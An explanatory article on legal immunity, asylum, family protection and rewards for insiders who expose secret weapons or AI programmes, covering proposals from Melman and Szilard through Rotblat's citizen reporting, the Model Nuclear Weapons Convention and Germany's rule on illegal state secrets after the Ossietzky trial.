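# Protecting and rewarding insiders who disclose secret weapons or AI programmes

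## What insiders know and what keeps them silent

A covert programme is research or production that a government or company hides from the public, a regulator or the other parties to a treaty. Most of the well-known examples are nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, but people drafting rules for artificial intelligence have recently begun to plan for secret AI projects too. A programme's insiders are the scientists, engineers, contractors and managers who know from their own work what it does. A single insider who talks to the right person can expose a programme that has been hidden for years.

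Many insiders keep quiet because talking may send them to prison or end their careers in the field, and in some countries the police will visit their families. Governments and treaty drafters have looked for ways to make reporting safer or reward it, through legal immunity, asylum, protection for relatives and money. The idea goes back at least to 1958, when the American engineer Seymour Melman proposed "inspection by the people" as a check on disarmament. Some of these measures are now ordinary law in fields such as finance, while others exist only in drafts.

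### What inspection from outside misses

Outsiders looking for a covert programme can use satellites to photograph buildings and trucks, and seismometers to detect nuclear tests. An inspectorate (the body that checks whether parties keep an agreement) can also send people to walk through a plant and account for the uranium. These methods find physical things, but a laboratory's purpose may not be apparent from its building. Bansak (2012) recounts that arms-control scholars around 1960 already wanted inspection to reach knowledge held "in the minds of human beings".

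Israel's reactor complex near Dimona shows how badly physical inspection can fail. American teams inspected it eight times between 1961 and 1969. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) draws on declassified files to describe how the staff spent weeks preparing for the visits and hid a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Israel had finished the plant by 1965. In January 1965, three American experts spent about ten and a half hours at the site and traced roughly 25 tonnes of uranium through the records and a partial count. Their main conclusion was that there was "no near term possibility of a weapons development program", according to the letter that Brown (1965), an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent to Congress with their report.

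According to that report, the team asked to start on Friday afternoon, but their hosts held them to Saturday, explaining that on a Friday too many people would still be at work and would have to learn what the visit was for. The Israelis seem to have been managing whom the inspectors met as well as what they saw.

Two years later, in February 1967, several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel had finished a separation plant at Dimona, or was about to, and was six to eight weeks from a bomb, according to Burr and Cohen (2024) in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. The State Department's intelligence bureau could neither prove nor disprove this, but it found parts of the account plausible and urged the next inspection team to look into it. The team went in April and reported flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. It is unclear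 whether the team had seen the sources' account. About a month later Israel assembled its first nuclear devices. Censors have blacked out much of the released memo, but the sources were right about the plant, though they may not have worked at Dimona.

Satellite images can also suggest a programme that does not exist. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons, chiefly because images of ammunition depots showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used for chemical munitions in the 1980s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published by this presidential inquiry in 2005, found that the trucks were the only real support for this chain of conclusions. It also found that the apparent rise in truck traffic from March 2002 may have come partly from American satellites photographing the depots more often. Analysts learned, in part by talking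 to former commanders of one of the most suspicious sites, that the activity there was conventional maintenance and logistics.

An insider can see much that a camera cannot. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a 2023 workshop report from Princeton University, gives the examples of whom a facility recruits, what it buys and what kind of science it does. A forbidden AI experiment may look like any other computing from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies partly on the chance that staff in a secret AI project will themselves fear what they are building.

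Insiders can also be unaware of important facts, so their testimony is much better at showing that a programme exists than that it does not. The WMD Commission notes that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks. An ordinary Iraqi chemist could have said truthfully that his own laboratory made no nerve gas, but that would have been little evidence that no other laboratory did.

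### Who reports, and to whom

Insiders who disclose a programme may be whistleblowers, defectors or paid informants. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A defector leaves a state and gives its secrets to another government, from conscience or for other reasons. Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he fled in August 1995, revealed work on the nerve agent VX that American intelligence had not known about, and the value of that information did not depend on why he left. A paid informant sells information, often while staying in the job, and may not object to the programme. One person can be all of these in turn, but a defector needs somewhere to live, while an informant who stays in the job mainly needs to avoid detection.

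The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, distinguished whistleblowing by specialists from reports by the general public. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he used the term "citizen reporting" for the wider system, in which individuals tell an international body about treaty violations by their own state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats as a separate case employees who unintentionally reveal a violation by lying badly when an inspector interviews them.

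An insider's legal risk depends heavily on whom they tell. Telling the employer is usually the safest option legally but the least useful if the employer ordered the wrongdoing, though people still try it. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, looked at six cases from AI companies with publicly named whistleblowers. It found that internal reports came first, outside reports followed, and the company changed something each time. Because all six cases became public, they are a poor guide to reports that went nowhere.

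A regulator can investigate and impose penalties, but an insider with secret information also needs a recipient to whom the law allows disclosure. A foreign government can offer asylum, but the insider's own government will probably call the disclosure espionage. An international body looks more neutral, but it has no territory where it can shelter anyone, and Rotblat pointed out that states treat disclosure even to such a body as treason unless their own law says otherwise. The press can make a programme known to everyone at once but cannot inspect anything or grant immunity. Insiders often end up going to the press. A United Nations report on whistleblowers and their protection describes insiders who become sources for public disclosure after finding internal channels blocked, oversight bodies ineffective and legal protection missing.

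### The obstacles, and a measure for each

Prosecution is the most obvious obstacle, and the law allows the least leeway on weapons secrets. According to Birchall's *Whistleblowers and Secrets*, even the Tshwane Principles, international guidelines that favour disclosure, let governments withhold information about weapons development. As the Open Society Justice Initiative summarises them in *New Principles Address the Balance between National Security and the Public’s Right*, the guidelines would protect officials who expose abuses in the public interest, and would always require disclosure of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It could be unclear which of these rules applies to a banned weapon that has not yet hurt anyone.

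Legal immunity for reports made through an authorised channel protects insiders from prosecution only if the state granting it intends to keep its word. A state running a covert programme is hard to trust on this, so its insiders need asylum to put them out of the prosecutor's reach. Rotblat listed what can happen without such protection: exile within the Soviet Union for the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a long prison sentence for Mordechai Vanunu, the Dimona technician who told the British press about the plant, and execution for Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had convicted of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to Moscow. The list includes a dissident, a whistleblower and two convicted spies, but Rotblat's point was that states use the same labels for all of them.

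Insiders also have reason to fear their employers. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) says that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying and dismissal. The direct remedy is to ban retaliation, or punishment for reporting. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argues that such a ban also signals that the government values people who come forward. But a ban has limited reach, because a court can reverse a dismissal more easily than it can establish why someone was not promoted. One employee of an AI company, quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

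Losing a career is a separate problem, because an expert in uranium enrichment may have only one possible employer in the country, and a ban on retaliation does not oblige anyone else to hire a known whistleblower. A reward can replace the lost income. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Exposing a secret weapons plant produces no fine to share, so a reward for it would need another source of funds.

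Most of the measures above fail if the insider's relatives can be harmed. Immunity for the insider does not protect a brother at home, and neither does asylum for one person. A family safeguard protects relatives, usually by admitting them to a safe country, preferably before the report becomes known.

Loyalty is harder to address through legislation. Rotblat compared insiders' reluctance to report to children's reluctance to tell on a brother or sister. He thought it would fade only if the law made reporting both a right and a duty, so that insiders who spoke up would no longer be betraying anyone. Insiders who doubt that anyone will act need a secure channel to a recipient with the power to investigate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines asylum guarantees with channels that withstand intense state surveillance. The combination makes sense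 because a promise of asylum is little use to someone whom the police catch sending the first message.

### A decision rule

A simple rule puts these pieces together. An insider reports when moral motive plus expected reward exceeds expected loss:

M + qR > pL

M is how much the insider values doing the right thing, expressed in money. R is the reward, and q is the chance of receiving it. L is the insider's loss if the state or employer finds out who reported, and p is the chance that they find out.

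These figures are invented. Suppose the chance of exposure is 30% and exposure would cost the insider $5m, counting prison, career and harm to the family. The expected loss is 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m. A $1m reward that the insider has a 20% chance of receiving is worth an expected 0.2 × $1m = $0.2m. Moving the family to safety might cut the loss from exposure to $1m, and the expected loss to $0.3m.

| Measure (invented figures) | Expected loss | Expected reward | Moral motive must exceed |
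|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5m | $0 | $1.5m |
| Reward only | $1.5m | $0.2m | $1.3m |
| Family moved to safety | $0.3m | $0 | $0.3m |
| Both | $0.3m | $0.2m | $0.1m |

On these numbers, the family safeguard improves the insider's expected outcome six times as much as the reward does. Matching it with money alone would take a $6m reward at the same 20% chance of payment. Guaranteeing payment would be cheaper than raising the reward, since a certain $1m has the same expected value as a 20% chance of $5m. A family's sudden departure could give the insider away, but even if exposure became certain, a resulting loss of only $1m would still be below the original expected loss of $1.5m.

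The result depends on which losses make up the $5m. For an unmarried engineer in a country with decent courts, most of the loss is to their career, so a safeguard for family would barely change the result.

A government hiding a programme has to worry about this calculation for every member of staff. Melman argued that a single leak could be enough. In another invented example, if each of 100 insiders had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 63%; with ten insiders, it would be under 10%. A violator therefore has reason to keep the group small, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says a small, well-vetted and closely watched team is a weakness of any method that relies on personnel. Assuming independence is also generous, because colleagues share the same fears and each may wait for another to go first.

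The rule treats moral motive as a fixed sum, but much of it depends on whether the report will achieve anything. An insider who values stopping a programme at $2m but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will act has a moral motive worth $0.2m. The fate of the 1967 reports about Dimona suggests that such pessimism can be reasonable. The rule also leaves out the possibility that payment weakens the motive it is supposed to supplement. Rotblat suspected something of the kind and thought that payment might be counterproductive. Researchers have since studied this effect, which is called crowding out.

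The rule also does not account for insiders who cannot tell whether they have anything to report. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey of staff at leading AI developers in which roughly half were not confident that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. This is presumably harder in a weapons programme where each worker sees only one part of the job. An average is also a poor way to describe a 30% chance that the police arrest one's child, because some people would refuse that risk however large the reward.

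Finally, weighing risks against rewards can also lead people to lie. Someone already abroad, with no relatives at home, has little to lose by inventing a story and might gain a reward or a residence permit. The WMD Commission describes an Iraqi chemist who told several intelligence services his story, which included a claim that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised that claim as absurd but still used other parts of his reporting; the CIA later judged him a fabricator. To guard against false reports, Rotblat suggested disregarding anonymous ones and punishing deliberate falsehood. Both measures also increase the risk for honest insiders, who must then give their names and may fear that officials will treat a mistake as a lie.

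## Proposals to make reporting a treaty right, 1958 to the present

National law makes it a crime to disclose a covert programme. From the late 1950s, several writers proposed changing this by treaty. Members of a disarmament agreement would have to let their citizens report violations to an international inspectorate, and would promise to protect those who did. The physicist Leo Szilard had argued as early as 1946 that civil society should help check compliance with nuclear agreements, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. The detailed schemes came between 1958 and 1961, around the time the United Nations put "general and complete disarmament" on its agenda.

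### Duty, asylum and a million dollars

In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) tried to fill a gap in his own study. He thought inspectors could watch nuclear tests and key factories fairly well, but a government could still hide production, for instance by not telling workers what their parts were for. Secret production would still need many workers, though, and any of them might talk. He estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any of the world's larger countries, would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour.

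His treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations. The inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain the duty and describe suspicious signs, such as orders for gyroscope parts of unusual precision. People would report by post. To check that the post was safe, the inspectorate would constantly mail itself test letters and treat any tampering as a sign of clandestine activity. It would automatically protect anyone who reported, if necessary by helping them move to another country. However, the test letters would not show whether the police were watching the few hundred engineers whose letters mattered most.

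Lewis Bohn, who had written about the idea at the RAND Corporation in 1956, wanted criminal law to back the duty. In a passage that Rotblat quotes, Bohn called for every member state to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from the inspectorate. Governments would also have to publicise this law, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. This requirement was shrewd because foreigners can check whether a government publicises a law much more easily than they can check whether it is hiding missiles.

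In *World Peace Through World Law*, the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn went further than Melman in protecting informants. Under their draft of a revised UN Charter, the General Assembly would regulate rewards for informants and "the provision of asylum to them and their families", and no nation could penalise an informant, directly or indirectly. Melman had written of moving people between countries but had not mentioned their relatives.

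In Szilard's *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), as Rotblat reports it, the accused government would pay the informant $1m tax-free, and the informant would return the money if the information turned out to be invalid. Paying before investigating spares an honest informant years of waiting for a verdict, but a dishonest one may disappear before the refund is due. The scheme also depends on the accused government for the money, and that government is unlikely to want to pay if the accusation is true.

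Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash meetings of scientists, proposed a scheme for encouraging informants that might work in the United States. The president would tell the public on television that any violation must be the work of "over-zealous subordinate governmental agencies" and that finding it was a patriotic duty, so an informant would be helping the government enforce its own policy. A presidential fund would pay a $1m reward, and the informant could take the money and their family abroad. Szilard saw that the scheme would not transfer well to the Soviet Union, where people would find it hard to believe that any agency had defied the government. He also worried that Americans would lose interest in searching if there were no hidden bombs to find.

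So he proposed a game in which the American government would appoint committees of three to seven people, each of which would hide a real bomb or rocket and earn a yearly bonus equal to its members' salaries for as long as the weapon stayed hidden. The government would deposit a description of each weapon with an international commission in a sealed, numbered envelope, among other numbered envelopes containing blank paper. Citizens would get a reward for reporting a weapon, and the government would then have to identify the envelope containing its description. Other countries could open perhaps fifty envelopes at random from time to time to estimate how long a weapon usually stayed hidden.

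Szilard claimed that a government could hide illegal weapons no better than the decoys in the game. This seems too optimistic, because a cheating government could have its most loyal people hide the real weapons and leave the decoys to amateurs. But the game would at least measure the chance of detection, which had to be assumed in the other proposals. It would also give informants an excuse, since anyone who reported a bomb could say they had taken it for part of the game.

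### The 1958 poll

All of these schemes needed people who would report on their own country. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, organised a poll in six countries in March 1958 to find out whether such people existed, and described it in a chapter of Melman's book. Interviewers asked three main questions. Would people favour a worldwide organisation that inspected countries to make sure none made nuclear bombs or missiles? Would they favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts? And if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would they report it to the organisation's local office?

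| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Support in the United States rose as the questions became more personal, though Evan had expected it to fall. The comments Americans volunteered may explain the rise. Opponents of inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while people willing to report talked about obeying the law. Among 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation Evan picked for its nationalism, 53% favoured inspection and 59% would report a violation.

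Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, identified a likely reason for such answers. The pollsters asked about "someone" making weapons, and it is unclear how many people took this to include their own government. It is much easier to promise to report a criminal gang or a foreign agent than one's own government.

Advocates have most often cited the result for scientists and engineers, 84% of whom said they would report, compared with 69% of everyone else. The poll included only 51 scientists and engineers and 3,578 other respondents, so sampling error alone puts the 84% figure within about ten percentage points either way. Evan also pooled the 51 across all six countries. If most of them were American, that alone would have produced a high figure, since 80% of all Americans said yes, compared with 50% of Britons. Rotblat treated the gap as significant and called scientists and engineers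 the key group for citizen reporting. They may well be, but mainly because they would recognise what they were looking at, and the poll is weak evidence that they are also more willing to report it.

Rotblat also overstated how representative the poll was and how uniform its answers were. He wrote that the samples matched the national populations by sex and age and that men and women answered alike. But Evan's tables show that only 61 of the 250 Indian respondents were women, and that 69% of Indian men were willing to report, compared with 44% of the women. In Japan, 43% of the sample were college graduates.

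These stated intentions show that most people in the democracies polled did not find a duty to report outrageous, which matters if a parliament has to pass the law. They are much weaker evidence of what an insider would do, because the question gave respondents certain knowledge of a violation and an office to take it to, and mentioned no punishment. In terms of the decision rule, the pollsters had set the expected loss to zero. Melman suggested that even half the stated support would be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament, but he did not extend this to the Soviet bloc, where he thought inspectors would have to do almost all the work themselves. Portnoy was more hopeful about Soviet citizens, but cited a 1964 survey from Norway, another democracy, in which respondents had overwhelmingly said they would cooperate.

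### How many insiders are enough

Melman's single-leak argument is easy to put as a formula. If each of *n* insiders reports with probability *p*, each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider's chance of reporting, *p*, is 1%, the chance that at least one reports is 87% for 200 insiders and 18% for 20. The low end of Melman's missile estimate, spread over a single year, gives a workforce of 40,000. With that many people, the chance that at least one reports is 98% even if *p* is only one in 10,000.

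However, *n* includes only people who know about the illegal activity. If 200 of those 40,000 workers understand what they are building, the same one-in-10,000 chance per person gives a 2% chance that someone reports it. Portnoy made this point about the V-2 rocket, which had over 80,000 parts. Building such a missile would take thousands of people, but he questioned how many would realise what it was, especially in a society as closed as the Soviet Union.

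The formula is also least reassuring where disarmament is most complete. Portnoy imagined a few scientists and politicians assembling three or four warheads that would fit in suitcases. One of the teams Melman asked to plan an evasion thought six men could operate some deadly weapons. If each man had a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is about 6%. The same team judged that the best way to cheat was to hide existing weapons as disarmament began, and Melman agreed. Rotblat replied that even a concealed nuclear arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities. His argument is convincing for a new bomb programme, but less so for a few finished warheads in a bunker.

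Insiders' decisions are also not independent of one another, because insiders can share an ideology as well as a fear. Melman's own historical cases, secret arms production in Weimar Germany and in Palestine, relied on the ideological commitment of large parts of the population.

Suppose a programme is equally likely to have a fearful mood, in which nobody would report, or a restless one, in which each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but with 200 insiders the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 49%, since half the time nobody would report. Adding another thousand people would barely help, because the figure can never exceed 50%. A shared influence of this kind always lowers the chance of a first report for a given average *p*. Changing what all the insiders fear, for instance with a credible offer of asylum, is therefore more useful than relying on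 their number.

A large population also produces false reports. If one in 100,000 people in a country of 50 million sends a mistaken or malicious report each year, the inspectorate receives 500 false reports and perhaps one genuine one.

### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy's article, published when American and Soviet negotiators were discussing limits on nuclear missiles, set out what the plan would need. Enough people must be willing to report violations and have a secure way to do so. They must also be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it. Whoever receives the reports must be able to tell whether they are true.

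He thought willingness would be the hardest to establish. He had no objection in theory to rewards and resettlement, but he found it hard to see how anyone could deliver the money, or protect an informer's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. He also had little faith in Bohn's criminal law, because people whose government officially requires disclosure but in practice demands secrecy will usually do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation. He put more hope in convincing people that the treaty was good for their own country.

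To address the travel problem, Szilard had proposed offices where an informant could walk in with their family, make a statement and receive asylum. The host government could still stop them from leaving the country, however. Other writers suggested telephone posts for anonymous calls, or a free radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy considered all of these more intrusive than necessary and probably more than governments would accept, and returned to Melman's test letters. On retaliation, he argued that suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation, and that the inspectorate could make spot checks. This might deter a government that expects to get caught, but it would not help an informant whose arrest nobody abroad hears about.

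Portnoy was more constructive about false reports, a problem earlier advocates had noted but not solved. His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government for comment, and only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. For arms control, he suggested passing reports about one country to its rival, which could check them against satellite photographs and information from its own spies. If suspicion remained, the accused government would have to explain itself and perhaps allow an inspection, with sanctions as the last resort.

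Portnoy admitted that this could expose legitimate military secrets and start endless quarrels over inspections. It also puts the insider at risk, because a letter to a neutral body that ends up with the enemy's intelligence service looks very much like espionage. Portnoy concluded that citizen reports should at first only supplement other methods, and suggested trying them on a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

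Portnoy cites a September 1960 newspaper report that a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force, and that Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". Szilard discussed the idea with Khrushchev that October and came away believing that Moscow would consider it seriously. He had not reached a final view on whether the Soviet government could create conditions in which its citizens would report.

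### Rotblat's revival and the Model Convention

The debate died down later in the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the intensifying Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave inspectors a new tool. Rotblat revived the idea after the Soviet collapse and narrowed it to a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He wanted the treaty to oblige each member to write the right and duty to report into national law. Some saw this as an attack on sovereignty. Rotblat replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and that even the British Parliament had accepted the precedence of European Community law.

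Rotblat also considered the hardest case, a dictatorship such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He argued that if Iraq refused to join, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted the bomb and would impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. This is a good account of why a dictator might sign, but it is weaker on how reporting would work afterwards, because an office in Baghdad would be useful only to someone who could enter it unobserved.

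Rotblat disagreed with Clark, Sohn, Szilard and Bohn about rewarding informants with money. He would pay their expenses and conceded that a reward might sometimes be a useful inducement, but he thought reporting should come from moral obligation and feared that payment would attract false reports. A government planning to cheat might also flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. Szilard's refund rule partly addresses the fear that payment would attract false reports, since informants would not profit from lies that investigators exposed. It would not deter a government from organising hoaxes, because the government would not be doing so for the reward.

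The fullest legal text is Costa Rica's *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007), a revision of a 1997 draft. Costa Rica submitted the revision to a meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. Under Article VII of the version that the United Nations circulated, persons "shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency", the proposed inspectorate. This responsibility "takes precedence over any obligation not to disclose information" under national security laws or employment contracts.

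Under these protections, a person who gives information about a known or suspected violation "cannot be arrested, prosecuted or tried on account thereof". Employers may not discriminate against them. Anyone who receives an adverse national decision because of their report may appeal to the Agency, whose ruling is final. An informant whose safety is at risk has a "right of asylum in all other States Parties". People who took part in a violation may escape punishment if they confess before the Agency hears of it from someone else, which gives each of them a reason to confess first.

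The draft Convention leaves two important points in square brackets, which usually means the text is not settled. The first is whether immunity requires good faith. This requirement would keep the Convention from shielding deliberate liars, but an honest insider may then have to prove their motives to an angry prosecutor. The second is money. The Agency's executive council "may decide to award monetary compensation" for important information, but the text sets no amount and gives no right to payment, so an insider deciding whether to risk prison could put very little weight on it.

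A more serious gap is that the article gives asylum to the person who reports but does not mention relatives, whom Clark and Sohn had covered almost half a century earlier. The article also grants immunity for reports of a suspected violation but offers asylum only to a person "reporting a violation", so a host government could argue that an insider who was honestly mistaken does not qualify for asylum.

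### New technology, old objections

When interest returned after 2010, much of it was in electronic devices. Bansak described how phones could form a seismic network to detect nuclear tests, an idea that Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms control official, was promoting. He still listed formal whistleblowing systems, but among the "less high-tech methods".

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, made the shift explicit by defining societal verification around data that people already generate, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. The definition excluded "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". The working group behind it included officials from the US departments of State, Defense and Energy.

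The group agreed that verification would benefit if citizens felt obliged to report violations. But like Rotblat, it saw espionage and treason laws as an obstacle. American law allows up to ten years in prison for passing on defence information, and a Russian law of 2012 extended treason to helping an international organisation against the country's security. Informants and their families would probably need asylum or an international witness protection programme, which NTI called "extremely difficult to implement". It also insisted that the Model Convention's protections exclude anyone who disclosed classified information, because governments would defeat any scheme that threatened their legitimate secrets.

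That exclusion would defeat the proposal's purpose, because a government running a covert weapons programme will classify it, leaving the people with the best evidence unprotected. The Model Convention already protects legitimate secrets more narrowly. Article V lets states act to prevent the disclosure of confidential information "not related to this Convention", so an engineer could report an illegal warhead without gaining any right to publish the design of a legal submarine. Some cases would be hard because evidence of a violation may be mixed with lawful secrets, but that is a reason to control who receives a report and what they may do with it.

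States had a chance to adopt a version of the idea in 2017, when they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Mian, Patton and Glaser argued in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) that information from insiders and ordinary citizens would be especially important for exposing weapons research. Two years earlier, a UN working group had listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* reports that the negotiators did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause", which would have set out mechanisms and protections. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, so the governments that declined to make reporting a treaty right had no nuclear weapons of their own.

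The main treaties now in force against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not make reporting a right, although drafters of AI agreements have begun to propose clauses that would. The nearest precedent that NTI found is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each member to make chemical weapons work by its own citizens a crime. Governments have therefore accepted that a weapons treaty can determine part of their criminal law. The convention requires them to punish a chemist who makes nerve gas, but not to protect a colleague who reports it.

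## The Weltbühne trial and Germany's rule on illegal state secrets

German law gives some protection to insiders who disclose secret weapons programmes. Since 1968 the German Criminal Code has excluded some facts from its definition of a state secret, including breaches of arms control agreements that Germany hides from its treaty partners. German lawyers call these illegal state secrets. In the Weimar Republic the country's highest criminal court had taken the opposite view, most famously in 1931, when it sentenced the editor of Die Weltbühne and one of his writers to prison over an article about aircraft.

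### The article and the trial

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep any air force after the First World War. On 12 March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist. According to the summary in BGH (1992), a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, Kreiser wrote that the coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa was really a branch of the navy. He also wrote that a similar unit at a Berlin airfield, called "Department M", had moved across the field and changed its name so that the defence minister would not have to admit to an inquisitive member of parliament that the M could stand for "military". He reported that each unit had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were at times outside Germany.

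On 23 November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison under a 1914 espionage law. The court accepted that the article was accurate in substance, because a military expert had testified that both units were disguised military establishments.

The judges reasoned that a fact could be a military secret even if the activity it revealed was illegal. The court had already said so about the Versailles restrictions in 1928, in a case against two other journalists, Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob. The judges thought publication endangered the country because foreign intelligence services could send agents and foreign armies could adapt their plans. An accusation that Germany was breaking the treaty could also have unwelcome diplomatic consequences, so by this reasoning a more serious violation gave the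 state a stronger case for secrecy.

The judges also held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could press for obedience to the law only through its institutions. The article gave a reason to doubt that this would work, since it described a ministry renaming a unit to avoid a question from parliament.

Ossietzky's defenders argued that the information was already in the record of a parliamentary budget committee from February 1928. The court replied that the article had added new details, and it based the conviction only on these: the move across the airfield, the new name, the comparison with the naval unit, the number of aircraft and their use abroad. An insider therefore could not rely on the general story already being public.

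Under German regulations of 1926, building military aircraft was a crime punishable by up to three months in prison, as Ossietzky's daughter later pointed out. The two men got 18 months, six times that maximum, for writing about such aircraft. According to a defence lawyer's notes, the judges said when announcing their decision that army leaders could have felt obliged to build an air force to defend the country. They did not make the same allowance for a journalist who felt obliged to expose one. Some lawyers of the time, including the former justice minister Gustav Radbruch, rejected the idea that the law should protect illegal secrets.

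Kreiser fled to France and avoided prison. Ossietzky stayed, served just under eight months and was released under an amnesty in December 1932. The Gestapo detained him after the Nazis took power, and he received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while in custody. He died in a clinic in May 1938 from the effects of his detention. The Nazi government had introduced the death penalty for betraying state secrets in 1934, as Brockhaus (2023) notes in *Geheimnisschutz und Transparenz*, a study of German secrecy law and whistleblowing.

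### The refusal to reopen the case

Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in July 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected her appeal in December 1992, without endorsing the 1931 judgment. German procedure allows a court to reopen a case because of new facts or evidence, or because a judge was corrupt, but not because of a legal error, however serious. Parliament had since changed the law, but that was not a ground for reopening the case either.

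She therefore needed new facts. Two historians wrote expert reports to show that the French army had already known about the secret air force. The BGH wanted proof that foreign governments had known the exact details on which the conviction rested. The only relevant French document the historians could cite was an intelligence report dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article appeared, and the French archive would not open its files. One of the historians had also written that the article added details to what the Allies knew, which the court counted against her.

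Her lawyers also argued that the judges of 1931 had deliberately misapplied the law. The court said the argument came too late and would have failed anyway, because protecting illegal secrets was not wholly untenable by the standards of the time. *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik* (Tscheu, 2024) describes the angry response. The lawyer Heinrich Hannover asked whether courts should show the same understanding for Nazi judges who had sentenced resistance fighters to death. His objection is a good answer to the remark about the standards of the time, but a weaker one to the court's main ground, because the procedural code did restrict the court. In November 1993, Social Democratic members of parliament proposed changing the code so that errors of law could justify reopening a case (Meyer, de With and colleagues, 1993, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Wiederaufnahmerechts*).

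### What the code says now

West Germany, founded in 1949, took almost twenty years to settle the question. In 1951 parliament gave its members a special defence for revealing secrets, and some scholars concluded from its unclear wording that illegal secrets no longer had any protection. Two later cases, both described by Brockhaus, prolonged the debate. In 1962 police searched the offices of the magazine *Der Spiegel* after it reported that the armed forces were badly equipped, and its publisher spent 103 days in custody before the courts declined to try him. In 1965 a court convicted Werner Pätsch, an employee of the domestic intelligence service who had told the press about an unconstitutional surveillance programme.

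The 1968 reform produced the present sections 93 to 97b. Under section 93(1), a state secret is something that only a limited group of people can access and that Germany must keep from foreign powers to avert a danger of serious harm to its external security. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform* (Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the reform, explains that this status depends on the need for secrecy, not on a "secret" stamp. A court can therefore check whether the government had a good reason for secrecy.

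Under section 93(2), however, a fact is not a state secret if it violates the "free democratic basic order", the core of the constitution. Nor is it one if it violates an international arms limitation agreement and Germany is hiding it from its treaty partners. Tscheu concludes that the Weimar articles on secret rearmament would not be punishable today.

The wording on arms is narrow. It does not cover a dangerous weapon that no agreement restricts, or a breach that Germany has admitted to its partners but not to its public. A secret AI project would be covered only if a court treated the agreement against it as an arms limitation.

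Section 97a limits the exemption. Anyone who passes an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and thereby creates a danger of serious harm to Germany's external security, faces the same punishment as a traitor, at least a year in prison. Collecting such a secret in order to hand it over is also a crime.

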